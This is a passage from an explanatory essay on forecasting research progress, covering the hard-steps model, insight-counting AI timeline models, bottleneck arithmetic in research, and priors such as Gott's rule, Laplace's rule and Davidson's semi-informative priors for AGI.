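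Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic challenge in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. They took the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Each step also seems to have happened just once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

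Mills and colleagues argue that a step can look unique without being unlikely. One reason is that evidence of other occurrences can disappear. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to a bacterium that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired a similar structure from a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them. Another reason is that the first organism to succeed can prevent others from doing the same, by taking the available resources or by changing the environment. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

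Mills and colleagues propose an alternative to Carter's model in which no step is hard. On this account, humans appeared late because the planet took billions of years to become suitable for them, partly through the build-up of oxygen, and each step followed fairly quickly once conditions allowed. They do not claim to have refuted Carter's model.

Hanson (2025) concedes in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that each known step might have been waiting for the right conditions, but objects that this doesn't explain why the gaps between steps are roughly equal, or why they are similar to the time Earth has left. Equal gaps are weaker evidence for hard steps than they seem, because the hard-steps model predicts them only on average, and any single history should be quite irregular. If the four gaps between five hard steps are random, the longest is at most three times the shortest in only 10% of cases.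 The fossil record is therefore more even than the model predicts, perhaps because researchers had some freedom in choosing which steps to count. The match with the time Earth has left is better evidence for hard steps, but it is a single number.

Hanson's list of ways in which a step can take time may be the most useful part of the exchange for research forecasts. A step can require a search at a constant rate, wait for an outside condition, wait for a process with a roughly fixed duration, or depend on a single chance that never returns. Only the search matches the Erlang model. Doubling the number of astronomers may halve the time needed to find an idea, but it can't halve the wait for a telescope that another industry has to make possible, or for a comet that returns every 76 years.

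### Counting insights in AI

The Median Group, a research organisation, built a model of this kind for AI in 2018. It listed past insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a system do more without using more resources. Users can enter their own beliefs about what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, or choose a standard distribution. The model assumes that the rest will arrive at the historical pace. According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the Median Group estimated that pace by fitting a straight line to insights since 1945 that were at least as significant as LSTM, a 1990s neural-network design for processing sequences such as text.

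The arithmetic resembles that of Hanson's survey of experts. If researchers had found a tenth of the insights in the 80 years to 2025, the rest would take another 720. By default, the model assumes that the total number of insights follows a Pareto distribution, a power law in which the chance that the total exceeds x times the number found so far is x^(−α). Epoch AI reports a resulting chance of transformative or general AI of 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median later than the year 3000. An exponent α of about 0.2 would give nearly the same figures. With that exponent, there is a 63% chance that the total is more than ten times the number found, and a 40% chance that it is more than a hundred times. The late median therefore comes mainly from the assumed distribution, and the historical list of insights is used only to set the pace of discovery.

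Epoch AI's staff gave the insights model 3% of the total weight when they combined five models. Davidson's semi-informative priors got 28%, and a model based on the computation needed to train an AI system got 50%. Epoch AI points out that the forecast depends on the assumed number of necessary insights and on the straight line, which could be too optimistic if researchers have already found the easy insights, or too pessimistic if more investment speeds up discovery. By design, the model also excludes progress from running known ideas on larger computers.

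### Nobody knows how many ideas are missing

The Median Group's list goes back to Han Dynasty China, according to *More Insight Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody in Han China could have known that a piece of mathematics would count as a step towards AI. A forecaster has to say how many ideas are still missing before AI is built, without the hindsight that lets historians identify the necessary ones.

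Forecasters also partly choose what counts as one idea. A forecaster could break each of the five missing ideas into ten smaller ones that researchers find ten times as fast. The expected wait would still be 25 years, but the standard deviation would drop from 11 years to 3.5, even though the problem had not changed. If the forecaster divides the ideas finely enough, they become the many small advances of the averaging view, and the forecast looks almost exact. This apparent precision is justified only if the smaller ideas arrive independently.

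When k is uncertain, years without a solution can increase the expected remaining wait. Suppose that the number of missing ideas is equally likely to be 5 or 100, that researchers find one every five years on average, and that they can't tell which number is right until they solve the problem. The expected wait is about 260 years at the start. After 25 years without a solution, it rises to about 330, because the failure makes 100 more likely. If k were known to be 5, the expected wait would be shorter after those 25 years than at the start.

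Sometimes researchers do have a list of what is missing, for instance when they have shown that a conjecture would follow from a few simpler statements. But such a list describes one route, and there may be others. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount a similar point about evolution. The biologist Ernst Mayr had argued that human-like intelligence was extremely unlikely to evolve, since only one of about 50 billion species had evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that even if every path to intelligence is unlikely, intelligence can still be likely to evolve if there are enough paths.

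Forecasters can also overestimate how many new ideas a problem needs, as mathematicians did with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

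## The view that interacting factors set the pace

Many problems depend on several factors that are all partly in place and improving at once, so the date of a solution depends on how those factors combine. The missing-ideas model, by contrast, treats each requirement for a solution as either met or unmet.

Suppose engineers want a household robot that never fails at a chore. For each chore, the robot has to recognise the objects, plan its movements and grip what it picks up. Its success rates are 0.9 for vision, 0.6 for planning and 0.3 for grip. All three have to reach 1, and each rises by 0.05 a year until it does.

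### Averages, products and weakest links

A test that scores the three skills separately and averages the results gives the robot 0.6. Its success rate on whole chores is lower, because it fails a chore if any one skill fails. If the skills fail independently, their success rates multiply, and the robot completes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16%, of its chores. If the skills fail on the same difficult chores, so that vision and planning always work when grip does, the robot completes 30%, limited only by grip, its weakest skill.

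| Year | Vision | Planning | Grip | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot won't be perfect for 14 years, because grip has 0.7 to go and needs that long. Extrapolating the average in a straight line gives only 8 years, since the average has 0.4 to go and starts out rising by 0.05 a year. After 8 years the robot's average score is 0.9, but it still fails at three chores in ten. The average also slows down, because vision stops adding to it after year 2 and planning after year 8. Someone who saw only the average could easily conclude that research was getting harder, even though every skill improved at a constant rate until it was perfect.

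The product is a better guide to how useful the robot is, but it isn't much easier to extrapolate. It rises from 0.162 to 0.216 in the first year. If it kept rising by the same amount each year, the robot would be perfect in 15 or 16 years, but if it kept growing by 33% a year, that would take about 6. Extrapolating the minimum gives the right answer, 14 years, but only because grip remains the weakest skill. If grip gained 0.15 a year, it would overtake planning after three years. Extending the early trend in the minimum would then give a forecast of less than 5 years for a perfect robot, although planning would take 8.

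Which improvement helps most also depends on how the factors combine. Raising any one skill by 0.1 raises the average by 0.03. If the rates multiply, adding 0.1 to vision takes the robot from 16% of chores to 18%, while adding 0.1 to grip takes it to 22%. If the weakest skill sets the limit, better vision makes no difference. Grip is then a bottleneck, a part whose slow progress limits the whole however fast the others improve.

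### Why products are so unequal

Multiplication can turn small differences into very large ones. In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, used this to explain why some researchers publish so much more than others. He counted physics papers by staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, dividing the credit for joint papers equally, and found about a 40-fold difference between the lowest 10% of those who published and the highest 5%. Physical abilities vary much less. Shockley thought the world-record speed for the mile was probably less than 1.5 times that of a good high-school runner.

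He proposed that publishing a paper takes several abilities, and that a person's output is roughly the product of those abilities. He listed eight, including thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write it up, and persisting with revisions. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8).

To see why the results are skewed, suppose each of the eight abilities is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below average, independently of the others. Someone with four strengths and four weaknesses then produces 1.5^4 × 0.5^4, or 0.32 times the average output, because a 50% gain doesn't make up for a 50% loss. Only about one person in seven produces more than the average, but together they account for two thirds of the total. The one person in 256 with all eight strengths accounts for a tenth of it. If output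 were the average of the eight abilities instead, it would range only from 0.5 to 1.5, with as many people above the average as below it.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Output should therefore be roughly log-normal, with many modest values and a few very large ones. The Brookhaven data fit this shape well, apart from the two most extreme people. However, Shockley first excluded 85 of the 180 or so staff as unlikely ever to publish in physics, a number he chose by trial and error to give the best fit. The staff list supported a similar number, since many of the people on it were biologists or medical physicists.

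He did not measure the eight abilities, and other explanations can produce a similar spread. He proposed one himself, that an invention requires someone to hold several ideas in mind at once. If an invention combines four ideas, someone who can hold six has 15 times as many ways to choose four as someone who can hold only four.

If the pace of a whole field is also a product of factors such as funding, tools, data and talent, a field that has all of them will progress many times faster than one that has most. A forecast based on the typical field would then greatly underestimate the pace of the best-placed fields.

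### Designs whose parts depend on one another

The robot's engineers can improve its grip without changing its vision, but in many machines a change to one part forces changes in others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple model of how this affects the pace of improvement. A product has n components, each with its own cost, and each component affects d components, including itself. In each attempt at innovation, engineers change a randomly chosen component, which gives new random costs to all the components it affects. They keep the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

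Suppose that a component's new cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and its starting cost. If d is 1 and the component now costs a tenth of its starting cost, one attempt in ten is an improvement. If d is 4, the four new costs have to add up to less than the four old ones, and when each old cost is a tenth of its starting level, about one attempt in 940 succeeds. Halving the cost of a cluster makes the next attempt half as likely to succeed when d is 1, and one-sixteenth as likely when d is 4.

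After a large number of attempts t, the cost of the whole product falls in proportion to

t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 in the example above. The exponent of improvement is 1/(γd), so it falls as the design becomes more complex. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes 10 times as many attempts if d is 1, but 10,000 times as many if d is 4. The number of components does not affect the exponent. When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by about 20%, which is typical of real products if cumulative production is used as a proxy for attempts.

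In real designs, some components are more tightly connected than others. A component can get cheaper through any cluster that contains it, so how fast its cost falls depends mainly on the smallest of those clusters. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly, and in the long run that cluster's size replaces d in the formula.

A few tightly connected components can cause long plateaus in total cost. Suppose one component, the bottleneck, can change only as part of a cluster of four, while all the others can also change in clusters of one or two. The others get cheaper quickly, until the bottleneck makes up almost the whole cost. Engineers can keep improving everything else without visibly lowering the total. The plateau lasts until one of the rare attempts on the cluster of four succeeds. The bottleneck's new cost is then, on average, a fifth of the cluster's old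 total. The other three components in the cluster usually become more expensive, but they soon get cheaper again through their smaller clusters. If the total settles at a fifth of its old level, the next success on the cluster of four is 5^4, or 625, times as rare, so the next plateau is much longer.

McNerney and colleagues simulated several seven-component designs, each 50,000 times. When one component was slow to improve, the design's cost fell in irregular steps. In a design with four equally slow components, the drops came at different times and the total cost stayed closer to its trend. Whether advances average out therefore depends on how many bottlenecks share the cost. A product with thousands of parts can still improve in jumps if one part dominates, and a pace measured over a short period can then be badly misleading, as with Stockfish.

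Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the main prediction on 27 technologies that improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They could find a map of which components affect which for only one of them, so they counted six keywords, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology. These words often describe one part causing trouble for another. Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in rates.

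This supports the model only loosely. Aircraft, flywheels and milling machines had high word counts, while MRI and CT scanners had low ones, but these technologies differ in many other ways, including how much they gain from faster computers.

### Research as a bundle of tasks

Research also has parts that can hold one another back, such as reading, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) modelled how much AI could speed up research. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them for its cost, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

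Jones describes the strength of bottlenecks with a number θ, which determines what kind of average to take. For the robot's three skills, the formula is

((0.9^θ + 0.6^θ + 0.3^θ) / 3)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, 0.6. As θ approaches 0, it becomes the cube root of the product, 0.55. When θ is −1, it is 0.49, and as θ falls further it approaches the minimum, 0.3. Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum are points on a single scale. A lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. When θ is −1, even an infinite score for vision would raise the result only from 0.49 to 0.6.

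A θ of −1 also describes tasks done one after another, so that their times add up. Computer scientists call this case Amdahl's law. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them. Making that part ten times faster leaves 9 + 10 = 19 days, so the whole project is 5.3 times faster. Making it a hundred times faster leaves 10.9 days, so the project is 9.2 times faster. Even if that part took no time, the other 10 days would remain, so the project can become at most ten times faster.

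In Jones's model, research managers also move money to where it helps most, which raises the limit. If AI does 90% of the work for almost nothing, the whole budget becomes available for the remaining 10%. If ten times the money gets that part done ten times as fast, the project takes one day instead of ten. The table gives the greatest possible speed-up when the tasks that AI takes over originally used 90% of the budget:

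| Strength of bottlenecks | Budget stays where it was | Freed money moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Times add up (θ = −1) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Weakest task sets the limit (θ → −∞) | no gain | 10 times |

If s is the share of spending on the tasks that become infinitely productive, the limit with a movable budget is

(1 − s)^((1 − θ)/θ)

This assumes that more money speeds up research, but money can't shorten steps with a fixed duration, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

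About two thirds of research spending goes on labour, and the rest on equipment, materials and buildings. If θ is −1, making everything outside labour infinitely productive would multiply the pace of research by only 2.25. If AI could improve only half of the non-labour tasks, the pace would be multiplied by 1.44. The share of human tasks that machines take over matters much more. Research would go 4 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive and took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. Jones therefore expects large gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development or particle physics. The AI proofs of 2026 fit the prediction for mathematics.

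The evidence that θ is about −1 is less direct. It comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and estimated how results depend on the people in a team. The study did not observe what happens when machines take over some of the tasks.

Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a large matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Strong bottlenecks could explain this, but it could also be that inverting matrices was only ever a small part of economic research.

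### Working around a bottleneck

These limits assume that the slow part stays as it is. A common reply is that people shift their effort to bottlenecks, because an improvement there is worth the most. In the robot example, the forecast of 14 years assumes that nobody changes jobs, but the vision engineers finish after two years. If they then move to grip and are as productive there as the people already working on it, grip gains 0.1 a year and reaches 1 in year 8, at the same time as planning. The naive extrapolation of the average is then exactly right. If engineers are only half as productive outside their own speciality, the robot is ready after nine and a half years.

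People can also find methods that need less of whatever is scarce. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this argument about AI research, where many AI researchers might have to share a fixed amount of computing power. If labour and computing power count equally and computing power stays fixed, unlimited labour can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/θ), where θ reflects how easily labour can replace computing power. An estimate of θ from American manufacturing, −0.4, gives a ceiling of about 6 times the current pace, while a θ of −0.2 gives 32 times. The note's author considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and expects θ to lie between −0.2 and 0.

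One of the author's reasons is that economists tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because a sudden influx of workers lacks enough equipment at first, but over time people invent processes that make better use of the extra labour. In AI research, more efficient algorithms let the same computers run more experiments. There may also be several routes to the same result, such as better-designed experiments or extrapolation from small ones, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

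The note also points out that estimates of θ usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI might change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the low ceilings, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is high. The author finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, but still considers a hard limit plausible.

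Whether people can work around a shortage of tests depends on the problem. The engineers in McNerney and colleagues' model try changes at random. In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Tom Cunningham argues that intelligence can't improve much on random trials when one test's result carries no information about the next. His examples include discovering new species and breeding plants by selecting the best of each crop. In protein folding, by contrast, the results follow a hidden pattern, and someone who has learned it can rule out many possibilities without testing them. If engineers could rule out 99% of the failures in advance, their success rate would rise from one in 940 attempts to about one in ten.

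Engineers can also redesign a product so that its parts depend less on one another. If this lowers d from 4 to 2, a tenfold cost reduction takes 100 times as many attempts instead of 10,000 times as many.

Removing one bottleneck often exposes another. As Jones notes, the AI system AlphaFold made predicting protein structures vastly faster, but this alone did not speed up drug design much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that coordination could be the next bottleneck. However many researchers a project has, they need ways to divide the work and combine the results. In the essay's view, these methods have usually improved fast enough in the past, but they might not if AI made research labour grow extremely quickly.

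### Data that could settle the question

Separate records for each factor would show whether effort moves to the bottleneck. In the robot example, the 8-year and 14-year forecasts predict the same scores for all three skills until year 2. By year 4, grip should have reached 0.6 if the vision engineers moved to it, and 0.5 if they didn't. The average score alone would take longer to interpret, because a forecaster would have to notice a change in its slope.

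Spending records would also help. Suppose that half of a research budget goes on tasks that AI then makes 100 times cheaper. In Jones's model, those tasks still take half the budget if θ is close to 0, about 9% if θ is −1, and 1% if the weakest task sets the limit. If their share fell at first but recovered over the following years as progress sped up, that would suggest researchers had reorganised their work around the cheaper tasks.

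Experiments could separate cause from coincidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving AI researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If larger teams could make up for smaller budgets, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. The trial would have to give teams time to change their methods, since a short one would probably make the bottleneck look stronger than it is.

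Jones suggests using AI benchmarks in a similar way. PaperBench, for example, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. Experimenters could vary the resources for some tasks and measure the effect on the whole replication. Mathematics benchmarks typically report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which is an ordinary average. By that measure, the household robot would score 60%, even if it completed only 16% of its chores.

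## The view that difficulty is unknown across orders of magnitude

The models described so far need an estimate of how much work remains, such as the number of missing ideas or the gap between a robot's skills and perfection. For many problems, nobody has a good estimate. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives the examples of an economical fusion reactor, machine superintelligence and the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people could estimate the cost fairly well.

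Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a single difficulty D, and that researchers solve it when their total effort reaches D. This leaves out luck and differences in talent. As a rough test of deep uncertainty, he suggests that no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. Three adjacent ranges of this size then contain at most 90% of the probability, so the plausible difficulties must span more than a factor of a thousand.

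For someone this uncertain, the probabilities form a broad, smooth hump when plotted against difficulty on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat line between the lowest and highest plausible difficulties. This is a log-uniform prior, where a prior is the probabilities a forecaster holds before seeing the evidence. He chose it mainly because it is easy to calculate with. In his illustration, the flat line is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range.

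### What failure so far implies

Suppose researchers have spent an effort x without success, and the difficulty is at most M. Their failure rules out every difficulty below x. The remaining probability is spread evenly over a logarithmic distance of ln(M/x), and raising the total effort to y covers ln(y/x) of that distance. The chance that this succeeds is therefore

ln(y/x) / ln(M/x)

If M is 100 times x, doubling the effort has a 15% chance of success. The table shows how the forecast depends on M:

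| Highest plausible difficulty | Chance that doubling the effort succeeds | Total effort for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 30% | 3.2x |
| 100x | 15% | 10x |
| 1,000x | 10% | 32x |
| 1,000,000x | 5% | 1,000x |

Two forecasters who disagree about M by a factor of a thousand can still roughly agree about the chance of success in the next doubling of effort, but they will disagree widely about the median date. That date also depends on how fast effort grows. Suppose x represents 40 years of work and M is 100x. If effort stays constant, reaching a 50% chance of success takes another 360 years. If cumulative effort grows by 5% a year, it takes 47 years, and at 10% a year it takes 24.

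If a problem is still unsolved after x units of effort, and M is the most effort it could require, one more unit has about a 1/(x ln(M/x)) chance of solving it. This chance falls as effort accumulates. If M is 100 times x, one more researcher-year has about a 2% chance of solving a problem that has already taken 10 researcher-years, but only a 0.02% chance if it has taken 1,000.

A 2022 forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses the same logic to argue that doublings of effort rarely differ greatly in value. If one doubling has only a 1% chance of solving a problem, a 10% chance takes about ten doublings, or a thousand times the effort. The post's author thought that a thousand times the resources would give humanity much more than a 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, which remained open until November 2026. One commenter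 argued that a school student who has spent 100 hours on a hard mathematics problem should give the next 100 hours more than a 1% chance of success, because some trick might work. Another replied that a student who had already tried every tool they knew could reasonably give a lower chance.

### When the prior should not be flat

That student is no longer ignorant, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that knowledge about a problem should change the prior. He gives the example of a problem that combines an unknown part with 1,000 units of unavoidable routine work. If the unknown part is log-uniform between 1 and 10,000 units, doubling the effort from 500 to 1,000 units can't solve the problem, but doubling it again to 2,000 has a 75% chance. A commenter on the 2022 post said that vaccines for COVID-19 were a problem of this kind. Going from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of success,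 because neither sum could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion did have an appreciable chance.

Sometimes researchers know a slow method that is certain to work, such as checking every case by computer. If that method takes 100,000 units of effort, the prior can be roughly flat below that figure, but it needs a spike at 100,000 to account for the possibility that no quicker method exists. Researchers may also see that a solution isn't close. For example, the formula gives a tiny chance that spending another $100 today would produce a fusion reactor, but nobody expects it to.

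The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Global Priorities Project's copy of the essay, asked how long to practise a spell from *Harry Potter* before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that the forecaster should multiply by the chance that the task is possible. That chance falls as attempts fail. Suppose it starts at 80%, and the difficulty of a possible task is log-uniform between 1 and 10,000 units. After 100 units without success, half of the range has been ruled out on a log scale, and the chance that the task is possible has dropped to 67%. Doubling the total effort to 200 units then has a 10% chance of success, compared with 15% for a task known to be possible.

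### The law of logarithmic returns

For a single problem, the logarithmic curve describes the forecaster's uncertainty, because actual progress is one jump from unsolved to solved. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argues that the actual progress of a whole field can follow the same curve. A field might have ten problems that take about 1 researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100, and so on. If researchers solve the easiest first, they finish the first ten problems after 10 researcher-years, the second ten after 110 and the third ten after 1,110. They solve about ten more problems each time total effort grows tenfold.

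Logarithmic returns require difficulties that spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and benefits that have little to do with difficulty. No single discovery can be worth far more than the rest, or progress will jump when it arrives. The order in which researchers work on the problems matters less. Cotton-Barratt tried an example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. They solve 16 problems with the first 200 units of effort and 58 with the first 1,000. Between those two points, the value of an extra unit falls to about a quarter of what it was, whereas under logarithmic returns it would fall to a fifth. It falls less because effort concentrates on fewer problems as others are solved. He doubts that such concentration happens much in practice, since work in a field usually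 raises new questions.

If effort grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so a field with logarithmic returns progresses at a steady pace. In the example above, a field whose effort grows by 5% a year solves about ten problems every 47 years. This could explain the straight lines in the averaging view, but those lines may bend when effort stops growing.

Cotton-Barratt offers several kinds of evidence for the law. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed it in 1978, after observing that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while scientific resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States rose roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, which fits the law if the effort spent on learning is proportional to production and improvements multiply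 one another's effects.

The first two examples are weaker evidence than they appear because effort grew over time, so the same records would fit a world in which discoveries came at a steady rate regardless of effort. A period of level effort would distinguish the two explanations, because only logarithmic returns would then predict a slowdown. The law does agree with the declines in research productivity that economists have measured. Cotton-Barratt expects it to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields. In young fields it grew with the square root of the total, so four times as many contributors meant twice as many first-rate ones.

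### Gott's rule and Laplace's rule

Often the only available measure of effort is the number of years a problem has been open. A rule proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott uses nothing else. It assumes that the forecaster is looking at the problem at a random moment between its beginning and its solution, so the share of the wait that has already passed is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. After n years, the solution will come within another m years if that share is at least n/(n + m). The chance of this is

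m / (n + m)

The median further wait equals how long the problem has already been open. A problem open for 40 years has a 50% chance of being solved in the next 40 and a 20% chance in the next ten. The median wait grows with the problem's age because each year without a solution is evidence of a low hazard rate.

The assumption that the question is asked at a random moment is doubtful. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* objected that interest in AI forecasts has been growing, so more people ask near the end than near the beginning. If the number of people asking doubles every ten years until the problem is solved, about half of everyone who ever asks will ask in the final decade.

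Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success after n failed years is 1/(n + 2), gives almost the same answer from a different starting point. At first it considers every yearly chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a forecaster multiplies the chances of failure for m further years, most of the terms cancel, and the chance that the problem stays open is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

This equals one half when m is n + 1, so 40 failed years imply a median further wait of 41.

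At the start of a project, Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance of success within ten years if a trial lasts a year, but 99% if a trial lasts a month, although the project is the same. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. For a problem that is still unsolved, it gives the same answer as Gott's rule. The length of a trial hardly matters after a long run of failures. After 40 years (480 months) without success, monthly trials give a median further wait of 481 months, or just over 40 years.

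*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a more basic criticism of the flat starting point, which is that it treats a chance of success between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many real processes rarely succeed.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's answer to these problems was to base the first-year chance on experience. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calls the result "semi-informative" because it uses some knowledge of how long similar projects take but none of how the work is going. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then in his preferred version the chance of success within m years, after n failures, is

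m / (N − 1 + n + m)

The N − 1 acts like extra years of failure before the work began. Laplace's rule adds one such year, and Gott's adds none. Davidson's central estimate of the first-year chance of AGI, 1 in 300, adds 299. After 40 failed years, the median further wait is therefore 40 years under Gott's rule, 41 under Laplace's and 339 under Davidson's estimate.

Davidson based the 1 in 300 on several reference classes, which are groups of similar past or current projects. He considered the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, from which he estimated a chance between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. He also argued that technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that the chance for AGI should be below 1 in 130. From mathematical conjectures, he estimated about 1 in 170.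 He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

A second setting controls how much failed years lower the estimated chance of success. In Davidson's preferred version, 50 failed years reduce a yearly chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 150. He also considered versions in which it fell only to 1 in 105 or as far as 1 in 600. He thought the fall to 1 in 600 was too large because the run of failures was not very surprising. The year in which counting starts matters little when the first-year chance is low. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but the chance was about 3% when Davidson gave ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then.

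The definition of a trial makes more difference. For trials based on researcher-years, Davidson assumed that research effort typically grows by 4.3% a year, but that effort in AI was growing by 11%. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many 1% increases in total effort as two and a half typical years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 typical years without success, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 more typical years. The formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% for calendar years.

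For trials based on computation, Davidson expected the price of computation to fall about a hundredfold by 2036. GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, had used about $4.6 million of computation, and he considered spending of $100 million to $100 billion on a single system by 2036. His central estimate of 15% was also high because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting much later than 1956.

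Davidson combined the three definitions with equal weights and a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. In 2021 this gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%). These figures are now out of date, and even in 2021 he meant them as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving.

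### Objections to forecasting from ignorance

Readers of Cotton-Barratt's essay asked why difficulty should follow any particular distribution. He replied that he had not set out to defend the Pareto distribution, which he had discussed alongside the log-uniform prior. The Pareto distribution follows from having no idea of the problem's scale, and Gott's rule is the case with an exponent of 1. Under both the Pareto and log-uniform distributions, the chance of success from another unit of effort falls roughly in inverse proportion to the effort so far. He preferred the log-uniform prior because people can judge a maximum difficulty more easily than an exponent.

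Forecasts that share this shape can still differ widely. Gott's rule gives the next doubling a 50% chance, while the log-uniform prior with M at 100x gives it 15%. Davidson argues that the family of distributions matters little once a forecaster has decided how hard the problem seemed at the start and how much weight to give past failure. He tested this with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chances were much lower than those of his main model in the early years, but within a few decades they differed by less than a factor of two. He considers the general argument inconclusive. If it is right, forecasts differ mainly because of their inputs, and reasonable choices of inputs gave him forecasts ranging from 1% to 18%.

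Those inputs depend on the reference class. A list of successful technologies leaves out the fields that failed, which Davidson tried to allow for in his lower estimate. A commenter on the report defended Laplace's original rule, noting that the founders of AI had been very optimistic. The commenter added that calling AGI "highly ambitious" might count the same failure twice, since people may know it is ambitious only because 65 years of research have not produced it. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour, and that even his best examples of quick, dramatic progress took more than 50 years on average. But he conceded that knowing about the failure might have influenced his range.

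He also pointed out that, oddly, too much optimism at the start can lower later forecasts. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success very likely, so the lack of AGI by 2020 raises the chance of impossibility to over 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, the chance of impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 6%.

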